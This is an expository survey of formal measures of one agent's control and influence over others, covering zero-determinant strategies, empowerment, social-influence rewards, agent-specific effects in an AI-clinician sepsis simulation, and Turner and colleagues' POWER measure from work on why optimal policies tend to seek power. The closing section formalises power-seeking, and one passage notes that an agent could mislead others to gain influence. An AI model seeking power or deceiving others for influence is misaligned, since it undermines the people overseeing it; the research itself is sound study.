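In some repeated games, a single player can guarantee a much more exact outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, X and Y, each cooperate or defect. They score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that when this game is repeated, X can set Y's average score, whatever Y does. Here, Y's average score is the outcome that X tries to control.

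Suppose X wants Y to average 2 points a round. She looks only at the last round and cooperates in the next one with the following probabilities:

| Last round | Y's score | Probability that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Only X cooperated | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Only Y cooperated | 0 | 2/3 | +2/3 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1/3 | +1/3 |

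The last column shows the change in X's cooperation from the last round, which counts as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. Every entry equals (2 − Y's score)/3, so X becomes less cooperative when Y has scored more than 2 and more cooperative when Y has scored less. Her cooperation always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't keep rising or falling forever. The changes must therefore average zero in the long run, which means X's strategy holds Y's average score at 2.

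If Y always cooperates, X cooperates two thirds of the time and Y averages 3 × 2/3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates a quarter of the time and Y still averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. X therefore controls Y's score completely, but X's own score depends largely on what Y does. X averages 3.67 when Y always cooperates and 0.75 when Y always defects.

The name "zero-determinant strategies" comes from the algebra in the original proof. In general, such a strategy enforces a straight-line relation between the two scores:

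$$\pi_Y=s\,\pi_X+(1-s)\,l$$

Here π is a player's average score, and X chooses the slope s and the baseline l within certain limits. The example above has s = 0 and l = 2. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) also gives a bound for games of limited length. After M rounds, Y's expected average in the example is within 3/M of its target, so 300 rounds are enough to bring it within 0.01, although X has no such control over any single round.

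Press and Dyson also found strategies that amount to extortion. With s = 1/3 and l = 1, Y's gain above 1 point a round is a third of X's. Y's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives X 3.73 points a round and Y 1.91. X fixes how the gains are divided, but Y still decides how large they are and can reduce them to zero by defecting every time, which leaves both players with 1 point a round.

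People don't always give in to extortion. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment in which people cooperated about twice as often with generous strategies, which bear more than half of any loss compared with full cooperation, as with extortionate ones, even though cooperating fully would have earned them the most in both cases. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* that extortioners play only a passing role in evolving populations if the population is large enough. The guarantee holds mathematically, but an extortioner who relies on the opponent to comply may earn less than expected.

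### Control in larger groups

A lone player usually loses much of this control as the group grows. Hilbe and colleagues illustrate this with the public goods game, in which each of n players either keeps one unit of money or puts it into a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, greater than 1 but less than n, and split equally among all players, including those who put nothing in.

Suppose r is 2 and there are five players. One player's contribution raises everyone's payout by only 2/5. If the other four all contribute, each of them gains 0.6 or 1, depending on what the lone player does. If none of them contributes, each gains 0 or 0.4. These ranges don't overlap, so the lone player can't hold the others' average at any fixed value. With four players the ranges are 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, which just meet at 0.5. In general, a lone player can fix the others' average only if

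$$n\le\frac{2r}{r-1}$$

*Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that one player can fix the others' total payoff only when the group or the multiplication factor is small.

Players can regain this control by forming an alliance, in which k of them adopt the same zero-determinant strategy. The table follows from Hilbe and colleagues' formulas with r = 2. The extortion factor is the extortioner's surplus divided by the average surplus of the others. A player's surplus is their payoff minus what they would get if everybody kept their money.

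| Players | Highest extortion factor for a lone player | Allies needed to fix the others' average | Allies needed for unlimited extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.11 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 34 | 50 |

The share of the group that must join to fix the others' average levels off at a third. The share needed for unlimited extortion is always half. Both shares are higher when r is larger.

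In a group of any size, a player can still guarantee that its long-run average score equals the average of the others' scores. It does this by cooperating with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who cooperated in the previous round. This strategy does not fix how much anyone gets.

Control depends on the type of game as well as the size of the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, one person has to bear a cost so that everyone receives a benefit. An alliance in this game can fix an outsider's payoff only if it includes every other player, and only at the benefit minus the cost. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) extends the theory to games that end after an unknown number of rounds, where a player's control also depends on the initial conditions.

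### What agents can do together

On a calm day, neither A nor B can move the cart to 2 alone, but they can do it together. They can reach five positions in one round between them, so someone who directed both agents would have log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of control. A has only three pushes, so even if B is willing to help, A can choose among at most three positions unless it can also tell B what to do.

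In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked how much coordination adds to the information that two agents' actions can carry to the next state. They compared the maximum when the agents choose independently (the total capacity) with the maximum when they coordinate (the joint capacity).

One example from Capdepuy and colleagues is equivalent to a cart that two agents push at the same moment, each by 0 or +1. If each agent tosses a fair coin, the cart ends at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its position carries 1.5 bits of information. If they coordinate so that each position is equally likely, it carries log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. This requires them to match their pushes more often than chance would, so each push carries 0.082 bits about the other. The gain of 0.085 bits is slightly larger than the coordination it requires.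 Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the opposite and could not explain the exception.

They also sampled about 1.5 million small systems with two actions per agent and four possible outcomes. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity in these samples, but this doesn't prove that it never could.

The gain from coordination disappears if we count only information that is new to someone who already knows the signal the agents use to coordinate. Once that signal is known, the agents' remaining choices are independent, so they can't carry more than the total capacity. The joint capacity is the better figure if one person directs both agents, because it describes that person's control. It overstates how much of the outcome the agents decide if they make their own decisions and share a signal that neither of them chose.

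Small changes to what agents can do may determine whether coordination helps at all. In another example by Capdepuy and colleagues, two agents stand on a row of tiles and can't occupy the same one. If each can only step left or right, the two have 2 bits in total, however close together they stand, and coordination adds nothing. If they can also stay put, the result depends on the distance:

| Gap between the agents | Independent choices | Coordinated choices |
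|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 bits | 2.58 bits |
| One tile | 2.92 bits | 3 bits |
| Two tiles | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

When the agents stand side by side, four of the nine pairs of moves leave both where they are. That leaves only six different outcomes (log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58). When the agents are two tiles apart, they can't collide, so all nine pairs lead to different outcomes.

An earlier paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007), seems to show that agents gain control by getting in each other's way. It simulated two agents on an 8-by-8 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's position, with some noise. When the agents were large enough to collide, their empowerment rose with how much information they had about each other. It also rose with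 their size up to a point, then fell when they became so large that they could hardly move.

But this version of empowerment averages over all the places where an agent might have started. On a grid that wraps around, this makes the agent equally likely to be anywhere after a step in any direction, so its position gives no information about which step it took. Collisions make the step detectable, because an agent that has just moved is more likely to be on one side of the other agent than on the opposite side. Even so, the empowerment values were all below 0.02 bits. This experiment is better evidence of what the agents could detect than of how much they could change.

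In the 2007 paper's second experiment, Capdepuy and colleagues put up to about 100 agents on a larger grid, where each sensed only how many others were nearby. Empowerment was highest at a medium density, even when they computed it separately for each sensor reading. An agent with nobody near it can move freely, but moving doesn't change its sensor reading, while an agent in a dense crowd can hardly move. If the sensor had read the agent's own position instead, empowerment would probably have been highest for an agent on its own.

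### Treating the other agents as noise

Capdepuy and colleagues mostly studied single steps and small sets of actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method for continuous systems, which adds up the effects of small pushes in a matrix F, to any number of agents. It uses a model from communication engineering called the interference channel. An example is several telephone conversations over wires that pick up each other's signals, so that each listener hears one intended speaker and the others as noise. In the multi-agent case, each agent sends its pushes to its own sensor, and the other agents' pushes interfere.

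With two agents, the matrix has four blocks:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}F_{AA}&F_{AB}\\F_{BA}&F_{BB}\end{pmatrix}$$

The block F_AB contains the effects of B's pushes on A's sensor readings, and F_BA contains the effects of A's pushes on B's. The diagonal blocks contain each agent's effects on its own readings. If F_AB is zero, A can ignore B.

Let S_A and S_B be covariance matrices that describe how each agent spreads its power over its pushes, and let N be the covariance matrix of the sensor noise. The total noise that A faces, and A's resulting empowerment in bits, are

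$$N_A=N+F_{AB}S_BF_{AB}^{\mathsf T},\qquad \mathfrak E_A=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\big|F_{AA}S_AF_{AA}^{\mathsf T}+N_A\big|}{|N_A|}$$

where the vertical bars are determinants. With more agents, N_A has one extra term for each of them.

A's best way to spread its power depends on the noise from B, which depends on how B spreads its own power, which in turn depends on A. Shah and colleagues solve this with iterative water-filling:

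1. Give every agent some starting way of spreading its power.
2. For one agent, add up the sensor noise and the interference from all the others.
3. Use ordinary water-filling to find that agent's best way of spreading its power against this noise.
4. Do the same for each of the other agents, and repeat until nobody's answer changes.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only how it spreads its power. Under certain conditions, the procedure reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

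The continuous cart from earlier, with the rule x′ = x + u, shows how much a second agent can cost the first. Over three steps, with a power of 1 and a reading error of variance 1, the squared gain is 3 and A has 1 bit on its own. Now let B push the same cart with the same power, and let both read its final position. All four blocks of F are the row (1, 1, 1), and each agent still does best by making its three pushes identical. B's pushes then add a variance of 3 to the reading error, so A's empowerment is

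$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{3}{1+3}\Big)\approx0.40\text{ bits}$$

B also has 0.40 bits. Giving both agents more power hardly helps, because each agent's signal and the noise from the other grow together. Neither agent can reach half a bit, however strong both become, although either one acting alone could have as many bits as its power allowed.

The two figures add up to 0.81 bits, but the final position carries 1.40 bits about both agents' pushes together. The sum is 0.59 bits lower because the other agent's pushes count as noise in each figure. If A's sensor also recorded B's pushes, A could subtract them from the reading, and its figure would return to 1 bit. If both agents were directed to push identically, the final position would carry 1.85 bits about their pushes.

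The agents can also avoid each other without communicating. Suppose both agents read the positions of two carts. A's squared gain is 4 on the first cart and 1 on the second, and B's is 1 on the first and 4 on the second. Each agent has a power of 1, and each reading has noise of variance 1. On its own, A would put 0.875 of its power into the first cart and the rest into the second, and get 1.17 bits. If B starts with the mirror image of that split, it adds so much noise to A's reading of the second cart that A moves all its power to the first. B then moves all its power to the second cart, and neither can gain by changing again. Each ends up with 1.16 bits, hardly less than it would get alone.

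These figures assume that B pushes at random, at full power, in whatever way gives B the most empowerment. A would have 1 bit if B pushed steadily to the right, because that adds no noise, and 0 bits if B saw A's pushes and cancelled them. The figure of 0.40 bits describes the case where both agents use their options to the full and neither responds to the other, so it may be far from what A controls given B's actual policy.

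### Pendulums and flocks

Shah and colleagues then simulated agents that use these numbers to choose their actions and have no other goal. An egoistic agent takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment for itself, and an altruistic agent takes the one that leads to the highest empowerment for another agent.

The smaller experiment uses two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent applies torque at its own hinge, senses its own angle, and computes empowerment 1.3 seconds ahead. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one usually swung upright, stayed there, and held the weaker one back through the tendon. When they were similarly strong, both could end upright, although each then generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated a weak one. When both were very weak, neither got upright.

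When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one got upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so if both were egoistic. Making the altruist stronger widened the range further. The left agent's own torque limit was the same in both cases, so the other agent's policy decided whether it could reach the position with the most control. (Shah and colleagues counted a pendulum as upright if it was within one radian, or 57 degrees, of vertical, which is rather generous.)

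The larger experiment has 125 agents that move at constant speed across a flat space whose edges wrap around. It builds on a standard flocking model by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, in which each agent tends to turn towards the average direction of its neighbours. Without further control, the agents soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment fell steadily. An agent that tries to turn away from an aligned flock gets pulled back, so it has little control over its own direction.

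Shah and colleagues then let each agent steer to maximise its own empowerment over its direction. The flock formed a band with two opposing streams of agents instead of aligning, and average empowerment stayed much higher. A common measure of order in flocks, the length of the agents' average direction, stayed near zero because the two streams cancelled out. That measure alone would not have distinguished the streams from agents moving at random.

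In a third version, 99 agents acted to maximise the empowerment of one leader, and the leader's empowerment rose. The 99 agents aligned with each other, while the leader moved in the opposite direction. So they gave the leader more freedom to move differently from them, rather than following it.

The behaviour depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with 2019 work by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose simulated agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. That aim is close to empowerment, but those agents formed a cohesive flock and all moved the same way. Agents that seek control therefore don't necessarily split into opposing groups.

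The method is also limited because the matrix F covers only small pushes around the uncontrolled path. If the wind would carry a cart deep into a pit, small pushes make no difference to where it ends up, so the method assigns A no empowerment even if one large push could stop the cart in time.

The other limit is that when an agent picks its next action, it assumes the others will do nothing at that step, even though it treats them as pushing at full power when it computes its empowerment. Recomputing at every step corrects some of the resulting errors, because each agent then sees where the others' actions have taken the system, but it doesn't help with actions that work only in combination. With the heavy cart that moves only if both agents push, each agent would find that its own push makes no difference, so neither would have a reason to start.

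## How much of an agent's effect runs through the other agents?

A can move the cart by pushing it or by getting B to push it. A's total effect on the cart includes both. To separate them, an investigator has to find out whether B's choices depend on A's and, if so, how much that dependence changes where the cart ends up.

### Influence on another agent's choice

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure how much one agent's action changes what another agent does. They take the probabilities of B's possible actions, given what A did, and compare them with the same probabilities averaged over everything A might have done. In bits, the influence of A's action a is

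$$c(a)=\sum_b p(b\mid a,s)\log_2\frac{p(b\mid a,s)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s)\,p(b\mid a',s)}$$

where b is B's action and s is the situation in which B acts. This is the same calculation as step 3 of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with B's choice in place of the sensor reading.

Suppose A pushes −1 or +1 with equal probability. B copies A's direction 90 per cent of the time and otherwise pushes the opposite way. Each of A's pushes has an influence of 0.53 bits. If A instead pushes +1 in nine rounds out of ten, each +1 push has an influence of only 0.04 bits, because B was likely to push +1 anyway, while each of A's rare −1 pushes has an influence of 1.79 bits. The average over all rounds is 0.21 bits.

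This average always equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Weighting c(a) by the probability of a gives a sum over all pairs of actions, weighted by how often each pair occurs, which is the definition of mutual information. Jaques and colleagues preferred the version for single actions because it has a direction, from A to B, and because an agent can use it to learn which of its actions had an effect.

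They used the measure to train agents, by adding influence to the reward the agents got from the game. Their two games, each with five agents, were hard for learning agents at the time. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if one of them cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a group that picks too fast ruins its supply.

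In the basic experiment, some agents received the influence reward and moved first, and the others could see their moves. These groups collected significantly more apples in both games than groups of ordinary agents did. They also did better than groups whose agents could see each other's moves but got no reward for influence. In Harvest, only the groups with the influence reward learned to play reasonably well.

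One influencer in Cleanup developed a kind of signal. It walked only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movement that there were apples they couldn't see. In a simpler test, an agent could either pick apples or let another agent out of a box. Ordinary agents never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs.

In these tests the investigators had access to B's policy, so they could work out what B would have done if A had acted differently. In a later experiment, each agent instead learned to predict the others from their past behaviour. The influence agents still beat the best earlier totals (275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest), which came from agents that could see each other's rewards. But the predictions were less reliable for agents out of sight, so an agent got the influence reward only when it could see the agent it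 was influencing.

These results show that the reward helped training in two games, but not that influence benefits the influenced agent. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways. Blocking another agent's path, for example, also changes what that agent does.

### Influence an agent could have

If A always pushes +1, its measured influence on B is zero, even if B would copy any push A made. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, avoid this by taking the maximum over all the ways A could choose its actions, just as empowerment does. They call the result transfer empowerment:

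$$\mathfrak E_{A\to B}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A_t;\,B_{t+1}\mid s)$$

If A can only push −1 or +1, this is 0.53 bits for the B that copies 90 per cent of A's pushes, however often A chooses each one.

During training, an agent rewarded for actual mutual information has to keep varying its actions, even after it has found the best one, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions. Transfer empowerment doesn't require this variation because it depends only on how B would respond.

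van der Heiden and colleagues tested both rewards in a task where one agent sends symbols to guide another to a landmark. The easy version had three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that only the sender could see.

| Reward and training | Easy: reached the landmark | Hard: reached the landmark | Hard: hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
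| Task reward only, agents trained separately | 32.0% | 30.1% | 60.8% |
| Task reward only, centralised training | 92.0% | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| With social influence | 88.0% | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| With transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

Transfer empowerment made a clear difference only in the hard version. In another task, three agents had to reach three different landmarks. They succeeded in 89.9 per cent of episodes with transfer empowerment, 80.5 per cent with centralised training alone, and 61.9 per cent with social influence.

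In the landmark task, the sender's potential influence grew because the listener changed its policy and learned to respond. An agent's influence over others therefore depends partly on their policies, and they can withdraw it by no longer responding.

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask a different question: does A's action make the other agents more certain about what to do? Even if all agents choose at the same moment, the method processes their moves one at a time in random order. After each move, it computes how far the entropy has fallen in the policies of the agents j whose moves are still to come:

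$$\Delta=\sum_j\Big[H\big(\pi^j(\cdot\mid s_{\text{before}})\big)-H\big(\pi^j(\cdot\mid s_{\text{after}})\big)\Big]$$

The average over many steps and orders is one of several scores they call Intended Cooperation Values. They wanted to assess each agent's contribution to a team without knowing the rewards, and suspected that certainty is often worth more to a teammate than extra options. In their example, one agent opens a lock on the shortest route to a target. This gives the other agent one more path to choose from, but makes it more certain about which to take.

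Greater certainty isn't a reliable sign that an action helped. In experiments mostly run over 500 episodes per game, agents' certainty and expected reward rose together when they had to surround an apple, but often moved in opposite directions in a game of tag. Predators did better when they kept their own choices open, and when a predator came close, its prey became more certain about where to run while its expected reward fell. In simulated football, certainty and expected reward didn't strictly match, and on average neither opponents nor teammates noticeably affected either one for the ball player.

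Selmonaj and colleagues also equate the fall in entropy with mutual information, but the two can differ. If B was certain to push +1 and A's action leads it to toss a coin instead, entropy rises by 1 bit, so the fall is −1 bit, whereas mutual information is never negative. The measure can also miss large changes in behaviour. When A switches from −1 to +1, the B that copies 90 per cent of A's pushes reverses its behaviour, but its policy has an entropy of 0.47 bits in both cases. Selmonaj and colleagues recognise this second problem and add scores that compare the policies themselves.

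### Influence on choices is not control of the system

None of these measures includes the cart. The table compares several versions of B, with A pushing −1 or +1 equally often on a calm day. The last three columns give the change in the cart's expected position when A pushes +1 instead of −1.

| What B does | A's influence on B | Direct effect | Effect through B | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
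| Idles | 0 bits | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Copies A's direction 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Opposes A's direction 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Always opposes A | 1 bit | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Always copies A, but B's lever is disconnected | 1 bit | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

A has the most influence on B in the last two rows. In one of them B undoes everything A does, and in the other B's response makes no difference to the cart. A's influence on B is also the same whether B copies or opposes 90 per cent of A's pushes, although the effects through B have opposite signs.

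In the second row, if A pushes +1, B pushes +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so B's average push is 0.8 and the cart's expected position is 1.8. If A pushes −1, the expected position is −1.8. The total effect is the difference, 3.6, of which 2.0 comes from A's own push and 1.6 from the change in B's.

B's copying nearly doubles A's effect but slightly reduces A's control. When B idles, the cart's position carries one bit of information about A's push. When B copies A 90 per cent of the time, the cart ends at 0 in one round out of ten, whichever way A pushed, so its position carries only 0.9 bits.

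### Tracing an effect through chosen agents

The cart is easy to split because the pushes simply add up and each agent acts once. Over many steps, B responds to A, A responds to B, and both respond to a system that they have already changed. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents by comparing three imagined courses of events, which they call worlds:

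1. A takes the alternative action, and everyone responds as they naturally would.
2. A takes its original action, and everyone responds to that.
3. A takes its original action, but the chosen agents do what they did in world 1, while everyone else does what they did in world 2.

The agent-specific effect is the outcome in world 3 minus the outcome in world 2. In the cart example, A's original push is −1, the alternative is +1, and B is the chosen agent. In world 3, A still pushes −1 but B behaves as if A had pushed +1, so the cart's expected position is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. In world 2 it is −1.8. The effect that passes through B is therefore −0.2 − (−1.8) = 1.6.

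An older tool, the path-specific effect, blocks some routes in a causal graph and measures the effect that passes through the rest. Triantafyllou and colleagues explain why this isn't enough, using simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician either accepts or overrides it. Suppose the clinician ignores the recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different recommendation might make the patient critical and bring the clinician in. But if the investigator blocks the direct route from treatment to patient, the patient's condition never changes, the clinician never responds, and the measured effect is always zero. If the investigator leaves that route open, the measured effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything. The three worlds avoid both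 problems, because the clinician responds to the real consequences in world 1 and the investigator measures the result of that response in world 3.

### What B would have done

World 3 raises the same problem as the lever that might have been reversed. Suppose A pushed −1 in one round and we know what B did. What B would have done if A had pushed +1 depends on why B copies only 90 per cent of the time.

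| Why B sometimes fails to copy | Effect through B if B had copied A | Effect through B if B had opposed A | Average over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin, biased nine to one, decides whether B copies or opposes | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| B's luck is independent for each push A might make | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| B's luck is noise-monotonic | 1.78 | 0 | 1.6 |

All three explanations fit the same experiments and give the same average effect. But after a round in which B opposed A, the effect through B is −2, −0.2 or 0, depending on the explanation.

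Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity. This requires an order for each variable's possible values, such as −1 before +1 for B's push. B's luck is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number never leads to an earlier value. If A pushes −1, B pushes +1 only when its number is above 0.9. If A pushes +1, B pushes +1 whenever its number is above 0.1. So if B pushed +1 after A pushed −1, its number was above 0.9, and B would also have pushed +1 if A had pushed +1.

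Because the condition doesn't restrict the possible records, data can neither refute nor support it.

Averaging over rounds removes the problem in the cart example, but not in general. In World 3, the state follows from one action, but B responds as it would have to the state that followed from another. When chance affects these two states, the result can depend on how they are related, which can't be measured because no experiment produces both at once. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average agent-specific effect is then not identifiable in general if the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

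The researchers tested how much a wrong assumption matters in a simulation where they knew the true model. Six agents move through a network and try to spread evenly over three final positions. From 500 failed runs, the researchers picked 854 alternative actions that would probably have led to success. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when they misjudged each agent's probability of acting at random by up to 0.05, but using the wrong order of values could cause large errors. Reversing the correct order did little harm, as one would expect, because the reversed list pairs the same outcomes.

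In the sepsis simulation, the researchers varied how much the clinician trusted the AI system, with 1 meaning that the clinician never overrides it. From runs in which the patient died, they selected actions that would have raised the chance of avoiding death by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40 per cent of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. So when a treatment seemed much better, it was often largely because it would have made the clinician act differently. At full trust, the effect through the clinician was zero, as it should be, but the path-specific measure was still positive.

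The true causal model was unknown here, so the figures depend on the monotonicity assumption. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar patterns. The clinician was also a computed policy, and the selected actions all had unusually large effects. The 40 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real clinicians transmit the effects of an AI system's advice.

### When the parts don't add up

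The effect through B and the direct effect, measured separately, add up to the total effect on the ordinary cart, but not when the two pushes interact. Suppose B always copies A, and A pushes instead of leaving the cart alone. The pushes interact on both the heavy cart, which needs both agents to push, and a cart with a catch that either agent can release, which moves one step if at least one of them pushes.

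| | Total effect | Through B, with A's action unchanged | Direct, with B's action unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cart, A switches from −1 to +1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Heavy cart | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cart with a catch | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The separate effects account for none of the heavy cart's movement and for twice the movement of the cart with the catch. In their later work on decomposing effects, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove a formula that always adds up. Let Y(a, b) be the outcome when A does a and the later actions are b. Let a₀ and b₀ be what originally happened, and a₁ and b₁ the alternative action and the responses to it. Then

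$$Y(a_1,b_1)-Y(a_0,b_0)=\big[Y(a_0,b_1)-Y(a_0,b_0)\big]-\big[Y(a_0,b_1)-Y(a_1,b_1)\big]$$

The term Y(a₀, b₁) appears twice and cancels. The first bracket is the effect through all later actions, including A's own. The second is the "reverse state-specific effect", the change from putting A's action back to what it was while everyone keeps their new responses. For the heavy cart, the first bracket is 0 and the second is −1, so under the formula the whole movement is A's direct effect. For the cart with the catch, the brackets are 1 and 0, so the whole movement goes through B.

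This split is as much a convention as a finding, because an investigator could just as well change A's action first and the responses afterwards. The total effect would be the same, but the heavy cart's movement would then go entirely through B, and the other cart's movement would be entirely direct. When actions interact, the share of an effect that runs through other agents depends on this choice of order.

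In one simulated sepsis case, the patient died after the clinician accepted the AI system's recommendation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the patient would have survived with a probability of 0.82. The formula attributes 0.374 of that 0.82 to how the AI system and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the other 0.446 to the treatment's effect on the patient.

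The effects through individual agents don't add up to their combined effect either. Across 8,728 selected actions, the sum of the effects through the clinician and the AI system differed from their combined effect by as much as 95 per cent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore divide the combined effect using Shapley values. They suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI system's responses shouldn't be blamed for them. In the case above, that would leave the clinician with 73.5 per cent of the blame.

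Another of their experiments shows a weakness in the method. Two simulated robots deliver objects on instructions from a language model. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to fetch, and the language model then told it to take the object to the green delivery point. The Shapley values credited that robot with the whole effect that came through later actions. The other robot got zero because it didn't respond. The language model did respond, but it also got zero because its instructions don't move anything by themselves.

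That is correct if the question is whose actions touched the system last. But by the same rule, if an agent C watched A's pushes and told B which way to push, C would get no credit even if B always obeyed, because World 3 fixes B's actions and B can't respond to C's new instructions. An agent that works entirely through others, like a manager or a general, may control a great deal and still have an agent-specific effect of zero.

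### Whether the others know

All these calculations assume that B keeps its policy when A's action changes. That is reasonable unless B knows that something unusual has happened, in which case it may choose a different policy.

Suppose a coin toss places a prize two steps to the left or right of the cart. A can see the prize and pushes towards it. B wants the cart to end as close to the prize as possible but can't see it, so B copies A, making a mistake in one round out of ten. An investigator takes over A's lever and sets the push without regard to the prize. If B doesn't know this, it keeps copying, and setting the push to +1 instead of −1 changes the cart's expected position by 3.6.

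If B knows about the takeover before it decides how to act, it can no longer learn anything about the prize from A's push. With the cart at 1, the average distance to the prize will be two steps whether B pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. If pushing takes any effort, B does nothing. The effect of A's push is then 2.0 and no longer includes the 1.6 that ran through B.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues formalised this distinction in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). In their causal games, each agent's policy is a separate variable in the causal graph. A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have settled on their policies, which then stay fixed. A pre-policy intervention happens earlier, so the agents can take it into account. To predict the effect of a pre-policy intervention, an investigator has to assume something about how agents choose, for example that each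 does the best it can given what the others do. Even then there may be several answers. If B lost nothing by pushing in the example, it would have no reason to prefer any of its three pushes, and the effect would depend on which one it picked.

Some of an agent's effects also appear only if the other agents know it has been put to sleep. If B holds back only because A would undo its pushes, putting A to sleep moves the cart only if B finds out and starts pushing.

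The post-policy figure is right for a single past action that surprised everyone, but not for a lasting change, because other agents tend to find out about it. Jaques and colleagues make a similar point about a version of their games in which agents send each other messages. The listeners learned only from their own rewards and could ignore any message, so a speaker who misled them would have lost influence over time. In a single encounter, nothing would stop the speaker from lying. The simulated clinicians' trust, by contrast, was fixed, so they would have kept accepting the same share of recommendations however bad the AI system's advice became.

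## Does more influence mean more power to reach one's goals?

Most of the measures so far ignore what the agent wants. Suppose somebody rewires A's lever so that it moves the cart the opposite way. On a calm day with B idle, A's empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because each push leads to a different position. But if A doesn't know about the rewiring, it fails whenever it tries to move the cart to either side. To capture this difference, some researchers start from a set of possible goals and work out how well the agent could achieve each one.

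### Average reward over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. For each R, they work out the most reward an agent could collect from its present state s, and then average over a distribution of reward functions:

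$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

V* is the largest total reward any policy can achieve, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If the cart's brakes lock after one calm round, A can settle in the best of three positions, so its POWER is 3/4.

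POWER covers the whole future, whereas empowerment in its original form covers only a single later moment. Turner and colleagues compare two systems in which an agent passes through an intermediate state before reaching a final one. In the first, choosing the intermediate state also determines the final state, while in the second, the agent can choose the two separately. Empowerment is the same in both systems at every horizon, but the agent has more POWER in the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that versions of empowerment that use the whole trajectory don't have this problem.

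An agent's POWER depends heavily on how rewards are distributed across states. If all the reward sits on one state, an agent trapped there has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If an agent's present state offers copies of all the options another state offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many reassignments give the present state higher POWER as give the other state higher POWER. They add that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, so counting them doesn't show how much power a particular agent has.

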